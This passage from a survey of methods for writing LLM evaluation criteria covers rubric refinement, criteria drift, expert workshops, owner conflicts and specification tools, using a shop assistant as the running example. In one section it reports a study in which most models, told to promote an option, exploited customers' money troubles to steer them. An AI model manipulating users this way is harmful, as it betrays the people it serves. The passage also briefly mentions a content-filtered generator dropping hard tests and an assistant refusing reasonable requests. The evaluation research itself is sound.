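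A model first writes a rubric that would explain the existing comments. It then uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer said about each marked passage. A judge scores each prediction from 0 to 10, and the model revises the rubric where its predictions were wrong. After ten rounds, the researchers keep the version that works best on a separate set of documents and test it on a third set.

| Source of the comments | No rubric | First rubric | Refined rubric |
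|---|---|---|---|
| Real comments on research proposals | 3.00 | 3.21 | 3.42 |
| Real comments on essays | 7.98 | 8.54 | 8.71 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 2.90 | 4.66 | 4.93 |

The average makes the method look better than it was with real comments, where the gains were much smaller. In the other seven tasks, a model wrote the comments from an existing rubric, so there was a fixed set of criteria to recover. The proposal test used only three documents, and its scores varied between runs by about as much as the rubric improved them.

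Still, the refined rubric for proposals was sensible. It grew from five criteria to nine, and one new criterion covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them. Extracting that criterion from scattered comments is useful because the reviewer may never have written it down as a general rule.

Comments can leave the same gaps as example answers. If the shop's owner writes "staff should have handled this" next to the $140 refund, the model still has to infer the limit.

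### How people reword criteria

In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) recorded how 15 practitioners at IBM revised their criteria while trying to get a judge to agree with them. Participants evaluated article summaries, emails that were supposed to be inclusive, and answers from a human resources chatbot. Each person did six tasks and could revise the criteria until satisfied. They ran the judge 131 times in total, or about 1.5 times per task, so they were often satisfied with their first attempt.

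When participants assessed outputs one at a time, 37% of their changes made a definition more specific. The next most common change, at 18%, was switching to a different judge model. The examples below are shortened from real edits.

| Type of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| More specific | Mentions different cultures and holidays | Also uses inclusive terms such as "holiday" and "festive" |
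| More general | Includes all cultures, backgrounds and genders | Includes all cultures and backgrounds |
| Simpler scale | Absolutely / somewhat / no | Yes / no |
| Added exclusion | Accurate and concise | Also contains no invented facts |

The more specific definitions often revealed disagreements. Some participants thought an inclusive email should mention every culture's holidays, while others thought it should mention none. One judged inclusiveness by whether the price in the email stayed within a $40 budget. All of them could have approved the criterion "the email is inclusive" and then graded the same email differently.

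After reading the judge's explanation, some participants also changed the result they had expected. This can be a correction, and one person said the explanation included things they had missed. But it can also be deference, where agreement improves because the person has adopted the judge's standard. To guard against this, an evaluator should record the owner's grade before showing them the judge's verdict.

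### Is drift just overfitting?

People who revise their criteria may be overfitting rather than discovering what they want. Their new rules may suit the examples in front of them but fail on others. The best evidence for this comes from EvalAssist, where Ashktorab and colleagues saw participants make their criteria so narrow that they worked for summaries of one article but not for summaries of others. One criterion required summaries to describe a dress worn by Vivien Leigh, including its price and date.

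The task encouraged narrow wording, since participants wrote criteria while looking at several summaries of the same article. The researchers recommend showing people more varied examples. They didn't run the criteria on a larger collection, so we don't know how often such wording would have caused wrong verdicts.

The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns in EvalGen is harder to interpret. The participants may have realised that their original rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standard to match the model's output. The shop's owner might likewise accept a seven-sentence reply because customers need the instructions, or because the assistant writes so many long replies that they start to seem normal.

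People's standards can also become stricter over time without changing their minds about which model is better. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two unnamed models. It includes only pairs of models that hadn't changed. The share of votes that both answers were bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among repeat voters. But when voters picked a winner, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend in 2024.

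These voters wrote new prompts each time rather than regrading the same answers, but the rise remained after the researchers controlled for the prompts' language, content and difficulty. For an application's owner, this means a reply that was acceptable in January might not be in December, even if nobody has changed the criteria.

Some evidence suggests that criteria drawn from particular outputs can apply more widely. In Feedback-to-Rubrics, successive revisions of a rubric generally improved predictions both on the documents used to revise it and on other documents, but a model rather than people made those revisions. None of the studies of EvalGen, Attune, iRULER or EvalAssist compared people's original and revised criteria on outputs they hadn't seen, so we can't say how much of the drift in their criteria was overfitting.

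#### A test that could tell them apart

Researchers could find out by keeping some outputs back:

1. The owner writes a list of criteria before seeing any outputs.
2. The evaluator randomly divides a varied collection of outputs into two sets. The owner grades set A and revises the list.
3. The owner grades set B as acceptable or not, without looking at either list or at a judge's verdicts.
4. An LLM judge applies the original and revised lists to both sets.

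Suppose the original list matches 70% of the owner's grades on each set. If the revised list matches 95% on set A and 90% on set B, most of what the owner learned applies to new outputs. If it matches 95% on set A but still 70% on set B, the revisions overfit set A.

This comparison would miss a change in the owner's standard, because the owner grades set B after the change has happened. To detect one, the evaluator could mix a few outputs from set A into set B and see whether the owner grades them the same way. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a similar method for research ideas. Participants rated a control idea in both of two waves, and the study subtracted each person's change on that idea from their later ratings of AI-generated ideas. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used votes on other unchanged models to estimate how far standards had moved each month. Adjusting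 for this reduced the average upward trend for a model from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

A larger experiment would also need a group of owners who revise their lists without seeing any outputs, since people might improve their criteria just by thinking about them longer. Researchers who compared experts, lay users and a model collected criteria before and after showing outputs, but the larger experiment would also need grades on new outputs.

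The shop's owner could do a basic version with 40 replies by grading 20, revising the criteria, then grading the other 20 along with five repeats from the first batch. Forty replies are too few to detect a small improvement, but they could reveal a criterion that applies to only one kettle. If the owner accepts a reply they rejected earlier, the evaluator can ask which grade they meant before changing the rubric.

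## Who should take part in writing the criteria?

The owner of the shop's assistant knows the refund limit, but customers can better judge whether a reply was clear, and the developer knows what the refund tool can and can't do. In fields like medicine or law, an owner without professional training may not notice that an answer is wrong. An evaluator writing criteria with the owner therefore has to decide who else should contribute, and who has the final say when the contributors disagree.

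### What experts, lay users and models contribute

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) compared criteria from people with different kinds of knowledge. The participants were five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users, of whom five had received nutrition advice and five had received help with their studies. Each person worked through three scenarios in one field, such as dietary advice for someone with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation.

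For each scenario, participants spent about 10 minutes reading the prompt and writing criteria. They then spent about 15 minutes reading outputs from three models and revising or adding to their criteria. Five models also wrote criteria before and after seeing the outputs. The table gives shortened examples.

| Scenario | Expert | Lay user | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a breakfast cereal | Recommends cereals with under 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein | Lists every ingredient and all the nutrition facts | Assesses the added sugar in detail |
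| Diet for Crohn's disease | Sets a fluid goal in ounces of half the person's weight in pounds | Explains what Crohn's disease is | Gives clear, practical advice suited to a 25-year-old woman with Crohn's |
| Weight loss | Doesn't include specific diets such as keto or intermittent fasting | Gives examples of high-protein, low-sugar foods | Advises against harmful or unsustainable diets |
| Feedback on a maths error | Tells the student that they divided when they should have subtracted | Points out the error and asks questions that re-teach the step | Uses suitable notation and shows the calculation step by step |

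In the weight-loss row, the dietitian's criterion and the model's are much the same, except that the dietitian has already decided whether keto is harmful, while a judge applying the model's criterion still has to decide. Most of the models' criteria stayed similarly close to the prompt. Before seeing any outputs, the dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions, while the lay users and models wrote none.

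Lay users paid more attention to layout and plain language, which experts often thought of only later. Before reading the outputs, the dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the text was understandable, but they wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards.

People and models responded differently to the outputs. When one output recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that ruled out both. The models mostly wrote criteria that described what the outputs already contained, which sometimes contradicted what the experts wanted. One model's criterion required the answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly food raises blood sugar, but a dietitian wanted the answer to avoid the term. Another criterion written by a model required a hint to include steps beyond the first, where a teacher wanted it to stop. No answer could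 meet all of these criteria if an evaluator pooled them.

The experts didn't always agree with one another either. Two teachers disagreed about the discriminant, the part of the quadratic formula that shows how many solutions there are. One added a criterion against describing what it does, while the other wanted the answer to cover its implications. Both could be right for different courses, so someone who knows which course the application is for has to choose.

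The comparison probably makes models look worse than they are now. The researchers collected the criteria in August 2024 from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and deliberately gave them minimal instructions and a single attempt, without the drafting, testing and pruning that systems like Rubricon use. The sample was also small, with twenty people in two fields.

The researchers also didn't test whose criteria led a judge to better verdicts. Experts' criteria were more specific, but a specific criterion can still be wrong. The fluid goal came from one dietitian, and a judge would apply it just as strictly even if most other dietitians disagreed with it.

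#### A staged workflow

Szymanski and colleagues propose involving each group at the point where it has most to add:

1. **Before there are outputs**, domain experts write criteria based on professional standards. A model adds basic checks that the output does what the prompt asks, and helps people reword vague criteria so that a judge can apply them.
2. **During usability testing**, lay users comment on clarity, layout and tone. Many teams run these tests anyway, so this adds little cost.
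3. **If the budget allows**, experts return to look for errors and omissions in the outputs. They annotate problems slowly instead of giving quick scores.

Experts list their criteria before reading any outputs, because an output can narrow their idea of what a good answer contains. Reading outputs can also change their criteria, which is called criteria drift, so they should save the first list and revise a copy after reading outputs. The evaluator can then see what changed and ask why.

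A model could reword criteria too much. Some participants left criteria broad on purpose, to mark questions that people should discuss. If a model turned all of these into precise yes-or-no checks, it could hide the fact that people hadn't settled those questions yet.

Nobody has tested the workflow in practice, and it has no separate stage for the owner. In the nutrition example, a dietitian can't sensibly decide whether to allow the term "glycemic index" without knowing whether the application is for patients or other dietitians. It would make sense for the owner to explain the application's purpose and users before the experts write anything.

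### How a team wrote criteria with experts

The same research group also watched a team write criteria for a real application. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 weeks in the development of a chatbot that advises university instructors on teaching. The lead researcher joined the team and observed its work for about 71 hours. Three people built the chatbot, and the closest thing it had to an owner was a scholar from the university's teaching centre, who set its goals.

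The developers first drafted criteria themselves from online advice about good teaching consultations, but found the results too generic. One of them guessed that the team's criteria would rate about six out of ten and that experts could raise this to "probably nine", but nobody measured either number.

The team then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts. The workshops had four steps:

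1. The developers explained the project and how an LLM judge would use the criteria.
2. The experts read the draft criteria and suggested changes.
3. They compared some of the chatbot's replies with the judge's scores and looked for disagreements.
4. They tried the chatbot themselves.

Experts made the criteria more descriptive by clarifying the questions that guided the judge, refining the scales and adding context where the judge's scores differed from their own. But they couldn't rerun the judge after changing a criterion, so they made only small edits and couldn't check whether an edit helped. One expert asked to be able to change a few words and immediately see what happened to the score. The study therefore shows that the wording improved, but not that the judge's verdicts did.

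#### What the experts found difficult

Several experts had trouble with the idea of an LLM judge. They kept thinking about how they wanted the chatbot to behave, while the developers wanted to know whether the criteria captured that behavior. "It took me a minute to figure out what we were actually doing," one said. Sample scores with the judge's explanations helped. Another expert would have liked to read the criteria before the workshop.

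An evaluator could avoid some of this confusion by asking only whether a reply is acceptable and why, then turning the answer into a criterion.

The experts also complained of fatigue, but mainly from tasks other than writing the criteria. The team had asked 18 experts to chat with a simulated instructor to collect example conversations. They produced more than 130, but one expert could manage only two or three at a time because the problems became repetitive. Later, experts found rating whole conversations against the finished criteria so tedious that the developers took over. One expert called the workshops "a bit intense", but the study gives more reason to spare experts routine grading than to leave them out of writing the criteria.

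Some experts worried about how their knowledge would be used. One described giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" for a project that was, in a sense, meant to take their job. The experts accepted this partly because they trusted their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts in advance whether their contributions will be used for training, evaluation or a finished product, and agreeing on limits. This advice matters more for outside experts who are paid by the hour than for a shop owner, who benefits directly from better criteria.

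### Settling disagreements

When more people take part, someone has to reconcile their views. *MultEval* (Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this. Anyone on the team can edit a criterion in a private workspace and run the judge to see which verdicts change. If they like the result, they submit the edit as a proposal, with examples attached. Colleagues test it, comment and vote, or propose another version. An administrator then accepts or rejects it. The tool can also put the most dissimilar examples first, so that people find disagreements sooner.

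MultEval sorts disagreements into five kinds, using an existing theory of how groups reach consensus. The shop examples and the suggestions for settling the disagreements are illustrative.

| Kind of disagreement | Example at the shop | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Whether "refunds above $100" includes postage | Clearer wording |
| Mental model | Whether the judge sees the whole conversation or only the last reply | Running the judge |
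| Information | Only the owner knows that the supplier replaces broken grinders for free | Sharing the fact |
| Goals | Whether to reduce refunds or keep customers loyal | A decision by the owner |
| Taste | Whether apologies should be warm or brief | A decision by the owner, perhaps after asking customers |

Sorting disagreements this way could save the owner time, because the evaluator could resolve some of them alone. But the kinds are hard to tell apart. Two of the researchers labelled 40 artificial proposals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they scored 0.48 for meaning, 0.41 for goals, and close to zero for the other three kinds. After they had resolved their differences, a model's agreement with their labels ranged from 0.23 to 0.61. It would be safer to ask people why they disagree than to rely on the labels.

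Chiang and colleagues tried the tool with four teaching experts, who had 30 minutes to write criteria for a chatbot. The experts spent the first ten minutes comparing lists they had written separately and agreeing on vocabulary. One thought a person working alone would have written two or three criteria instead of the group's seven. They had few disagreements, probably because they worked at the same university and had similar professional views. They struggled most with how specific to make the criteria. One suspected that small changes in wording didn't affect the judge, but the group didn't have time to test this.

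At first the group didn't want an administrator, because "we're all equal", but they soon chose one, who accepted the initial proposals without reviewing them. The software gave this person the final say, but they saw the job as purely logistical. Four experts could therefore produce a sensible rubric without anyone taking responsibility for what the chatbot was supposed to do. An owner could take that responsibility, provided everyone knows which decisions belong to the owner and which to the experts.

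### Why results often lead to no action

Even when a team agrees on its criteria, it may not know what to do with the scores. In early 2025, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who worked on products built on language models, in fields including healthcare, law and education (*Results-Actionability Gap*, 2026). They identified ten common practices, including quick informal tests (described by 12 people), collecting user feedback (17 people) and persuading colleagues that evaluation was worth doing.

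The interviewees also described five main challenges. Ten struggled to agree on the aims of evaluation, 13 to define what counted as good and 13 to choose a method, while ten lacked the necessary technology or staff. The most common challenge, which affected 17 of the 19, was turning results into improvements.

Sometimes feedback was useful but didn't point to a solution. A young Black woman who tested one chatbot said it seemed patronising, which the team hadn't noticed. This is a good reason to involve users, but the team still didn't know whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the structure of the conversation. In other cases, a low score had too many possible causes, including the prompt, the model and the document retrieval system.

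Some teams hadn't decided how they would respond to a bad score. One interviewee asked colleagues what they would do if the product scored 0.5 on "groundedness", meaning that the source documents supported only half of the content in its answers. The best answer was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether they would withdraw the product. The team had chosen groundedness partly because it was the measure people were "rejecting the least".

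Van der Maden and colleagues recommend three habits they saw in more successful teams or in earlier research:

- Before building a component, write down how it is likely to fail, how the team will notice and what it can change in response.
- Keep a record of observations, and ask experts to explain why an output failed instead of just marking it wrong.
- Change one thing at a time and measure the effect.

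These suggestions come from interviews, so we don't know how much they help. But the first one is easy to apply when writing criteria. For the shop, the evaluator could ask what will happen if the assistant issues a $140 refund itself. The developer might answer that they would build the limit into the refund tool, which would be more reliable than adding another instruction to the prompt. If nobody can say what they would do about a low score for friendliness, the criterion probably needs to be more specific. Both conversations need someone with the power to change the application.

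### Can owners be trusted to set the criteria?

One objection to involving owners is that they may go easy on their own applications, and some anecdotal evidence supports this. One person interviewed by Chiang and colleagues said a team had "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do" from the requirements it received. The interviewee who asked about groundedness feared that the team would ignore the score "if we don't like it". None of these studies measured how often this happens.

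Owners may also want things that are bad for their users. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as customer assistants in 540 everyday situations. Each model first recommended one of two options and was then told to promote the other. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it used the customer's money problems as a reason to take the voucher.

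Fourteen of the models promoted the option they were told to promote, and 12 used customers' distress or money problems to do so. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception, and promoted the option in at most 2.1% of replies. Across the nine open models, the share of replies that promoted the option rose from 13.9% without instructions to 54.1% with them, and to 62.5% when the prompt added that management and the legal team had approved the goal. The researchers invented the sales goals, so the study doesn't show how many businesses give models such instructions.

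If the owner of the airline's application wrote the criterion "persuades the customer to take the voucher", the manipulative reply would pass. But a model that generated criteria from the airline's prompt might well write the same one, because the prompt includes the sales goal. Leaving the owner out therefore wouldn't stop the owner's intent from shaping the criteria, and nobody would have asked whether that intent was acceptable.

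Legal scholars have described how a developer's interests can conflict with a user's. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses a specification that tells models to put a developer's instructions above a user's. If a company gives an assistant secret instructions that conflict with what the user wants, the assistant may violate the duty of loyalty that the law expects of a human agent. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) applies a similar idea to assistants that try to keep people talking. It notes that each reply can seem helpful on its own, so criteria for single replies may miss the problem. Its proposed remedies include independent review against criteria based on users' interests.

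#### Minimum requirements from other people

A reasonable reply to the objection is to let owners define the application's purpose, while users, experts or outside bodies set minimum requirements that the owner can't remove. Suppose a customer tells the shop's assistant that money is tight and asks for a refund on a broken $90 kettle. The assistant calls a replacement the safest choice for someone in that position and never mentions the refund.

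| Criterion | Who sets it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a replacement before a refund | Owner | Pass |
| Passes refunds above $100 to staff | Owner | Doesn't apply |
| Answers a direct request for a refund | Customers or a consumer body | Fail |
| Doesn't use a customer's hardship to steer their choice | Customers or a consumer body | Fail |

The minimum requirements should be pass-or-fail, so that a friendly tone can't make up for manipulation. The owner's criteria are still needed, because no consumer body would know about the $100 limit.

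Some evidence suggests that users can supply requirements that models miss. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), many generated rubrics left out features that mattered to the communities whose artifacts the images showed, and some misrepresented the artifacts. Others were good enough to start from, so the study suggests asking communities to criticise a generated draft. *MonitrLLM* (2026) describes a system that collects a community's tasks and definitions of success. In a pilot, this information led to findings that the researchers couldn't have obtained from conversations alone.

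The evidence for including outside bodies is weaker and consists mostly of proposals. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator. It also recommends letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

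Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which ranked models while listing the model developers OpenAI and Cohere as customers. Such a firm has a reason to favour its clients, though this doesn't show that the rankings were biased. Political or ideological conflicts are harder to detect, and disclosing who pays the evaluator won't reveal them.

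Outsiders may also not understand the application. A rule that every medical chatbot should tell users to see a doctor would be sensible in a tool for the public but pointless in one for doctors. So there should be few minimum requirements, and owners should be able to challenge one by explaining publicly why it doesn't fit.

Detecting violations is also hard. When Jiang and colleagues asked LLM judges whether a reply used the customer's situation to push an option, their average accuracy was at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%. An evaluator who adds a criterion against manipulation should have people check a sample of the verdicts, including some passes.

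Finally, an evaluator should keep a minimum requirement even if every output meets it. The team that built the teaching chatbot considered a criterion less important when most scores on it were perfect. That makes sense for comparing two models, but an assistant that has never exploited a customer's hardship could start doing so after someone changes one line of its prompt.

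## Can a written specification from each developer be enough?

An application specification, which a model turns into criteria and test cases, is a compromise between generating criteria from a prompt and writing them with the owner. It can be enough to cover rules the owner already knows, if the owner also checks some of the model's output, but it can't cover decisions the owner hasn't made.

An outside evaluator with hundreds of applications would find it far easier to ask each developer for a page of text than for a meeting. Many developers already have some of that text in policy documents or launch checklists. But those documents were written for other purposes, and POLICY-TREE-GEN missed many of the engineers' rules when given similar ones. A page the owner writes for evaluation should be easier for a model to use.

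### How ASSERT turns a specification into tests

In June, Microsoft (2026) released ASSERT, an open-source tool for testing applications against a written specification. The owner first describes the behaviour to test and the application's tools. Microsoft's *Turn specs into evals for any agent with ASSERT* sets out four stages that follow this description.

| Stage | What ASSERT does | What the owner can change |
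|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the behaviour | Expands the description into definitions and edge cases, then drafts a list of allowed and forbidden behaviours | The definitions and the list, before the next stage starts |
| 2. Write the tests | Writes single messages and longer scenarios, some ordinary and some designed to cause failures | How many tests there are and what they vary, such as the type of customer |
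| 3. Run the application | Runs the tests, with a model playing the user in longer ones, and records replies and tool calls | Which application to test and how long conversations can last |
| 4. Judge the results | Has an LLM judge label each conversation and cite the rule and the action behind the verdict | The questions the judge answers and what counts as a yes |

The owner has the best chance of catching a misunderstanding in the first stage, because the tests and verdicts both depend on the list it produces. But ASSERT's project site shows a single command running the whole process, so an owner in a hurry could easily miss that chance and go straight to the scores.

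*AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the method behind this stage on two broad concepts, hateful rhetoric and digital empathy. A model surveys the literature, simulates a panel of experts and drafts a detailed definition, which a second model criticises. One human expert per concept spent about 15 hours reviewing the results, and both gave the method's definitions one out of five for clarity. The main problem was inconsistency. For example, the list of groups that followed the definition of "target group" added migration status and left out some of the characteristics in the definition.

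Both experts were co-authors, and the study didn't test whether clearer definitions lead to better verdicts. Still, its findings give owners a good reason to read the expanded version of what they wrote. Agarwal and colleagues also warn that simulated experts can't replace real ones. A literature survey might help define "treats customers fairly", but it won't contain the shop's refund limit.

### A specification for the support assistant

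The shop's owner might write the following:

- **Must:** Look up the order first. Offer a replacement before a refund if it would arrive in time. Pass the request to staff if refunds on one order, including postage, would total more than $100.
- **May:** Issue smaller refunds without asking staff. Write a longer reply when the customer needs instructions.
- **Must not:** Promise a refund that still needs approval. Blame the courier or anyone else without evidence.
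- **Tools:** Order records, stock levels, delivery tracking, refunds and a queue for staff.

A model could derive these three criteria from it, among others:

| Criterion | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Refunds on one order never total more than $100, including postage, without staff approval | Code adds up the refunds in the record of tool calls |
| The assistant offers a replacement before a refund if one would arrive in time | An LLM judge reads the conversation, stock levels and delivery dates |
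| The assistant doesn't promise a refund while staff are still deciding | An LLM judge reads the conversation |

It could also write a test case in which a customer returns a faulty $95 grinder and asks for the $10 postage back too, and the shop has no replacement in stock. The assistant should pass the request to staff, because the specification now counts postage, which brings the total to $105.

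An assistant that sent every refund to staff would meet all three criteria and be nearly useless. ASSERT's sample file for a travel planner guards against this by having the judge decide separately whether the planner broke a rule and whether it refused a reasonable request. In Microsoft's five example scenarios, the planner broke a rule in three and refused a reasonable request in two. A single overall score would hide that the planner had both problems.

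### Microsoft's evidence

Microsoft tested ASSERT on five behaviours, including sycophancy and unsafe health guidance. Given the same written description, ASSERT produced tests that covered about 1.2 times as much of the intended behaviour as those from a simpler in-house method. They also revealed about 1.5 times as many cases worth inspecting. Microsoft reports only the ratios, so coverage could have risen from 50% to 60% or from 20% to 24%.

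In a separate study of more than ten behaviours, LLM judges typically agreed with people in 80–90% of cases, while people agreed with one another in about 90%. Subject-matter experts also reviewed 15 generated test sets and found that they generally matched the intended policies well.

These results are encouraging, but they come from the tool's maker, Microsoft. The behaviours it names are mostly broad and relevant to many applications, so the results are weaker evidence about rules that only one owner would know. Microsoft doesn't report asking application owners whether the tests matched what they wanted.

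Microsoft also warns that "vague specifications still produce vague scenarios". If the shop's owner wrote only "handle refunds sensibly", ASSERT would have little more to work with than the original prompt. Tests can also go missing without any error message. According to ASSERT's guide to best practices, a model with a content filter may leave out hostile or unusual cases when it writes the tests. The application could then get a high score because the difficult tests were left out.

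### Who checks the specification?

A model can look for contradictions in a specification, but only the owner knows whether it describes the right behaviour. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses this problem for computer programs. Someone who asks for code to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 might want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. Both are reasonable, and only the person who asked can say which one they want.

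Lahiri proposes testing specifications for two properties. A specification is sound if it accepts correct outputs, and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. An evaluator can estimate both from a set of correct examples by altering each one so that it becomes wrong. The specification should accept all the originals, and its completeness is:

completeness = (altered examples that the specification rejects) / (all altered examples)

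For the shop, "never refund more than $100 in one payment" is sound but incomplete, because the assistant could refund a $120 order in two payments of $60. "Pass every refund to staff" would catch that but isn't sound, because it rejects a $20 refund the owner would be happy with.

These tests can catch faults that people miss. Expert reviewers had given a "strong" rating to one specification for finding the items that two lists share. It required every item in the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats, but an empty result always meets that requirement. An automated check found the problem. The check still needs examples that someone knows to be correct, and for an application those have to come from the owner.

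#### Asking only the useful questions

Owners don't have time to approve dozens of examples, so the evaluator should choose ones whose answers will be informative. TiCoder does this for code. It writes several candidate programs from one request, then looks for inputs where their outputs differ. It shows the user one of these inputs with a possible output and asks whether that output is correct. The user can answer yes, no or undefined. For a request to find the items that two lists share, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user answers no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep repeats.

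In a study of 15 professional developers, participants correctly judged AI-written code 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. The study was small and used short benchmark problems, but the improvement is large given that developers answered only a few yes-or-no questions.

The same method could improve the shop's specification. A model might write this question for the owner: "The customer wants a refund of $95 for the grinder and $10 for postage. The assistant refunds the $95 immediately and refers the $10 request to staff. Is that acceptable?" The specification could support either answer. The owner can reply in seconds, and the evaluator can keep the example as a permanent test.

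TiCoder finds ambiguity only where its candidates disagree, and comparing several generated rubrics has the same limitation. An evaluator should therefore also ask about common subjects such as spending limits, even when every rubric treats them the same way.

#### Rules the owner can click on

Some owners may find it easier to point to what they want than to describe it. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, present a system that lets people set rules for a web application by clicking on its parts. On a shopping site, a user could click the button that applies a promotional code and then the order total. This creates a rule that the button must always change the total:

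P(total changes | customer applies the code) = 1

Here 1 means every time and 0 means never. FlowCheck then analyses the application's code without an LLM judge, so the same code and rules always give the same result.

The researchers wrote 14 to 21 rules for each of four applications and had an agent introduce 30 faults that broke some of them. FlowCheck caught all 30 with no false alarms. When the researchers asked three models to find the faults without the rules, the best one found 26. FlowCheck had an advantage because it was given the exact rules that the faults broke, but the comparison still shows why written rules are useful. Without a rule stating what a favourites button was for, one model found that the button did nothing for one tier of customer but classified this as not a defect.

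Models can also write these rules, though not yet reliably. For one of the applications, FlowCheck could use 34–44% of the rules written by Claude Opus 4.7, 41–65% of those by DeepSeek V3 and 45–100% of those by Gemini Pro. Most of the unusable rules expressed sensible expectations but contained errors in names or syntax, which better instructions might fix. A usable rule may not be one the user wants, though, and Vir and colleagues haven't yet tested the system with users. FlowCheck's rules could also fully express only 11 of the 23 failures the researchers saw while building test applications. The method would suit the shop's refund limit much better than its wish for friendly replies.

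### How detailed should a specification be?

Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 72 people who had taken courses in writing software requirements. Each person used ChatGPT-4o to complete one of two programming tasks, such as suggesting free times for a meeting.

A third of the participants could start immediately. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, constraints, assumptions and acceptance criteria. The rest filled in a longer template that also covered rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and ways to choose between valid results. Everyone then predicted how well their code would do on 33 hidden tests.

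| Specification | Average tests failed | Predicted minus actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | +23 points |
| Short template | 19.7 | +6 points |
| Long template | 11.4 | −22 points |

The short template barely helped, while the long one cut failures by nearly half. Much of the improvement came on tests of rules that should always hold. The code failed 93% of these tests without a specification and 31% with the long template.

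Onagh and Nayebi conclude that explicit specifications improved people's judgement of their code, but the figures support only the narrower conclusion that people stopped being overconfident. Those who used the long template were underconfident by about as much, and the short template led to the most accurate predictions at this stage. Underconfidence is usually the safer mistake because it leads to more checking, but an owner who distrusts a good application may waste time on unnecessary checks.

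The long template's benefit is also less certain than the averages suggest. In an analysis that adjusted for the task, its advantage over no specification was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The template also made people plan before they started, which might have helped even if the model had never seen what they wrote. A current model would probably guess more of the missing rules than ChatGPT-4o did. The hidden tests covered rules that the researchers considered plausible, so they don't measure how well a specification captures an owner's more unusual wishes.

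Still, the experiment suggests that an evaluator should ask owners for more than a goal and a few constraints. "What must never happen?" and "What must be true every time?" are good questions to include. Having a tool read the whole answer also helps, because people who filled in the long template mentioned, on average, only 60% of its contents in their prompts.

### Can a judge follow a long specification?

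Each extra rule gives the judge more to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models given a conversation and a policy could list exactly which rules the conversation broke. It used 1,000 invented conversations, each with three versions of a policy. The table shows results for GPT-5.5, which scored best overall on a measure that allows a few mistakes.

| Type of policy | Average number of rules | Exact list, reading the whole policy | Exact list, judging one rule at a time |
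|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 47.8% |
| Adds exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 51.5% |
| Also uses invented concepts | 33 | 12.9% | 12.1% |

This test is strict because the average conversation broke about six rules, and the whole list counted as wrong if it had one mistake. When GPT-5.5 read the whole policy, it missed or wrongly added 10%, 15% and 31% of all the rules on either its list or the correct one. The benchmark has no human results for comparison, and newer models may do better.

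Exceptions caused many of the errors in the second type of policy. Models often applied an exception because one phrase seemed to match, and overlooked context that ruled it out. The shop's replacement rule could lead to the same mistake. If a customer mentions a birthday, a judge might assume a replacement would come too late, even though it would arrive two days before the party.

Judging one rule at a time, together with any related exceptions, helped GPT-5.5 only on the second type of policy. It helped smaller models much more. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B, for example, rose from 2.0% to 42.3% on the same type of policy. An evaluator who wants to use a small, cheap model as the judge should therefore split the specification into individual rules first.

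Results with more practical policies are mixed. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026), a model checked 11 loan applications against 36 rules and correctly marked 11 of 13 known departures from the lender's policy. It also found some departures that nobody had marked, but wrongly flagged others. For one of the two it missed, it identified the departure but marked the rule as met because the application had disclosed the problem. *PROBE* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, reported worse results on policies that require interpretation. For one policy, only 18% of the violations the judge reported were real, and for another, which the researchers classed as critical, none were.

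Small changes in wording can also change a judge's verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a judge that passed an agent's work in all three runs under the original policy. When the researchers moved an exception about authorisation to the front, without changing the policy's meaning, the judge failed the same work. An owner who edits a specification should therefore rerun the judge on some conversations that people have already graded, even if none of the rules has changed.

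### Sharing rules between applications

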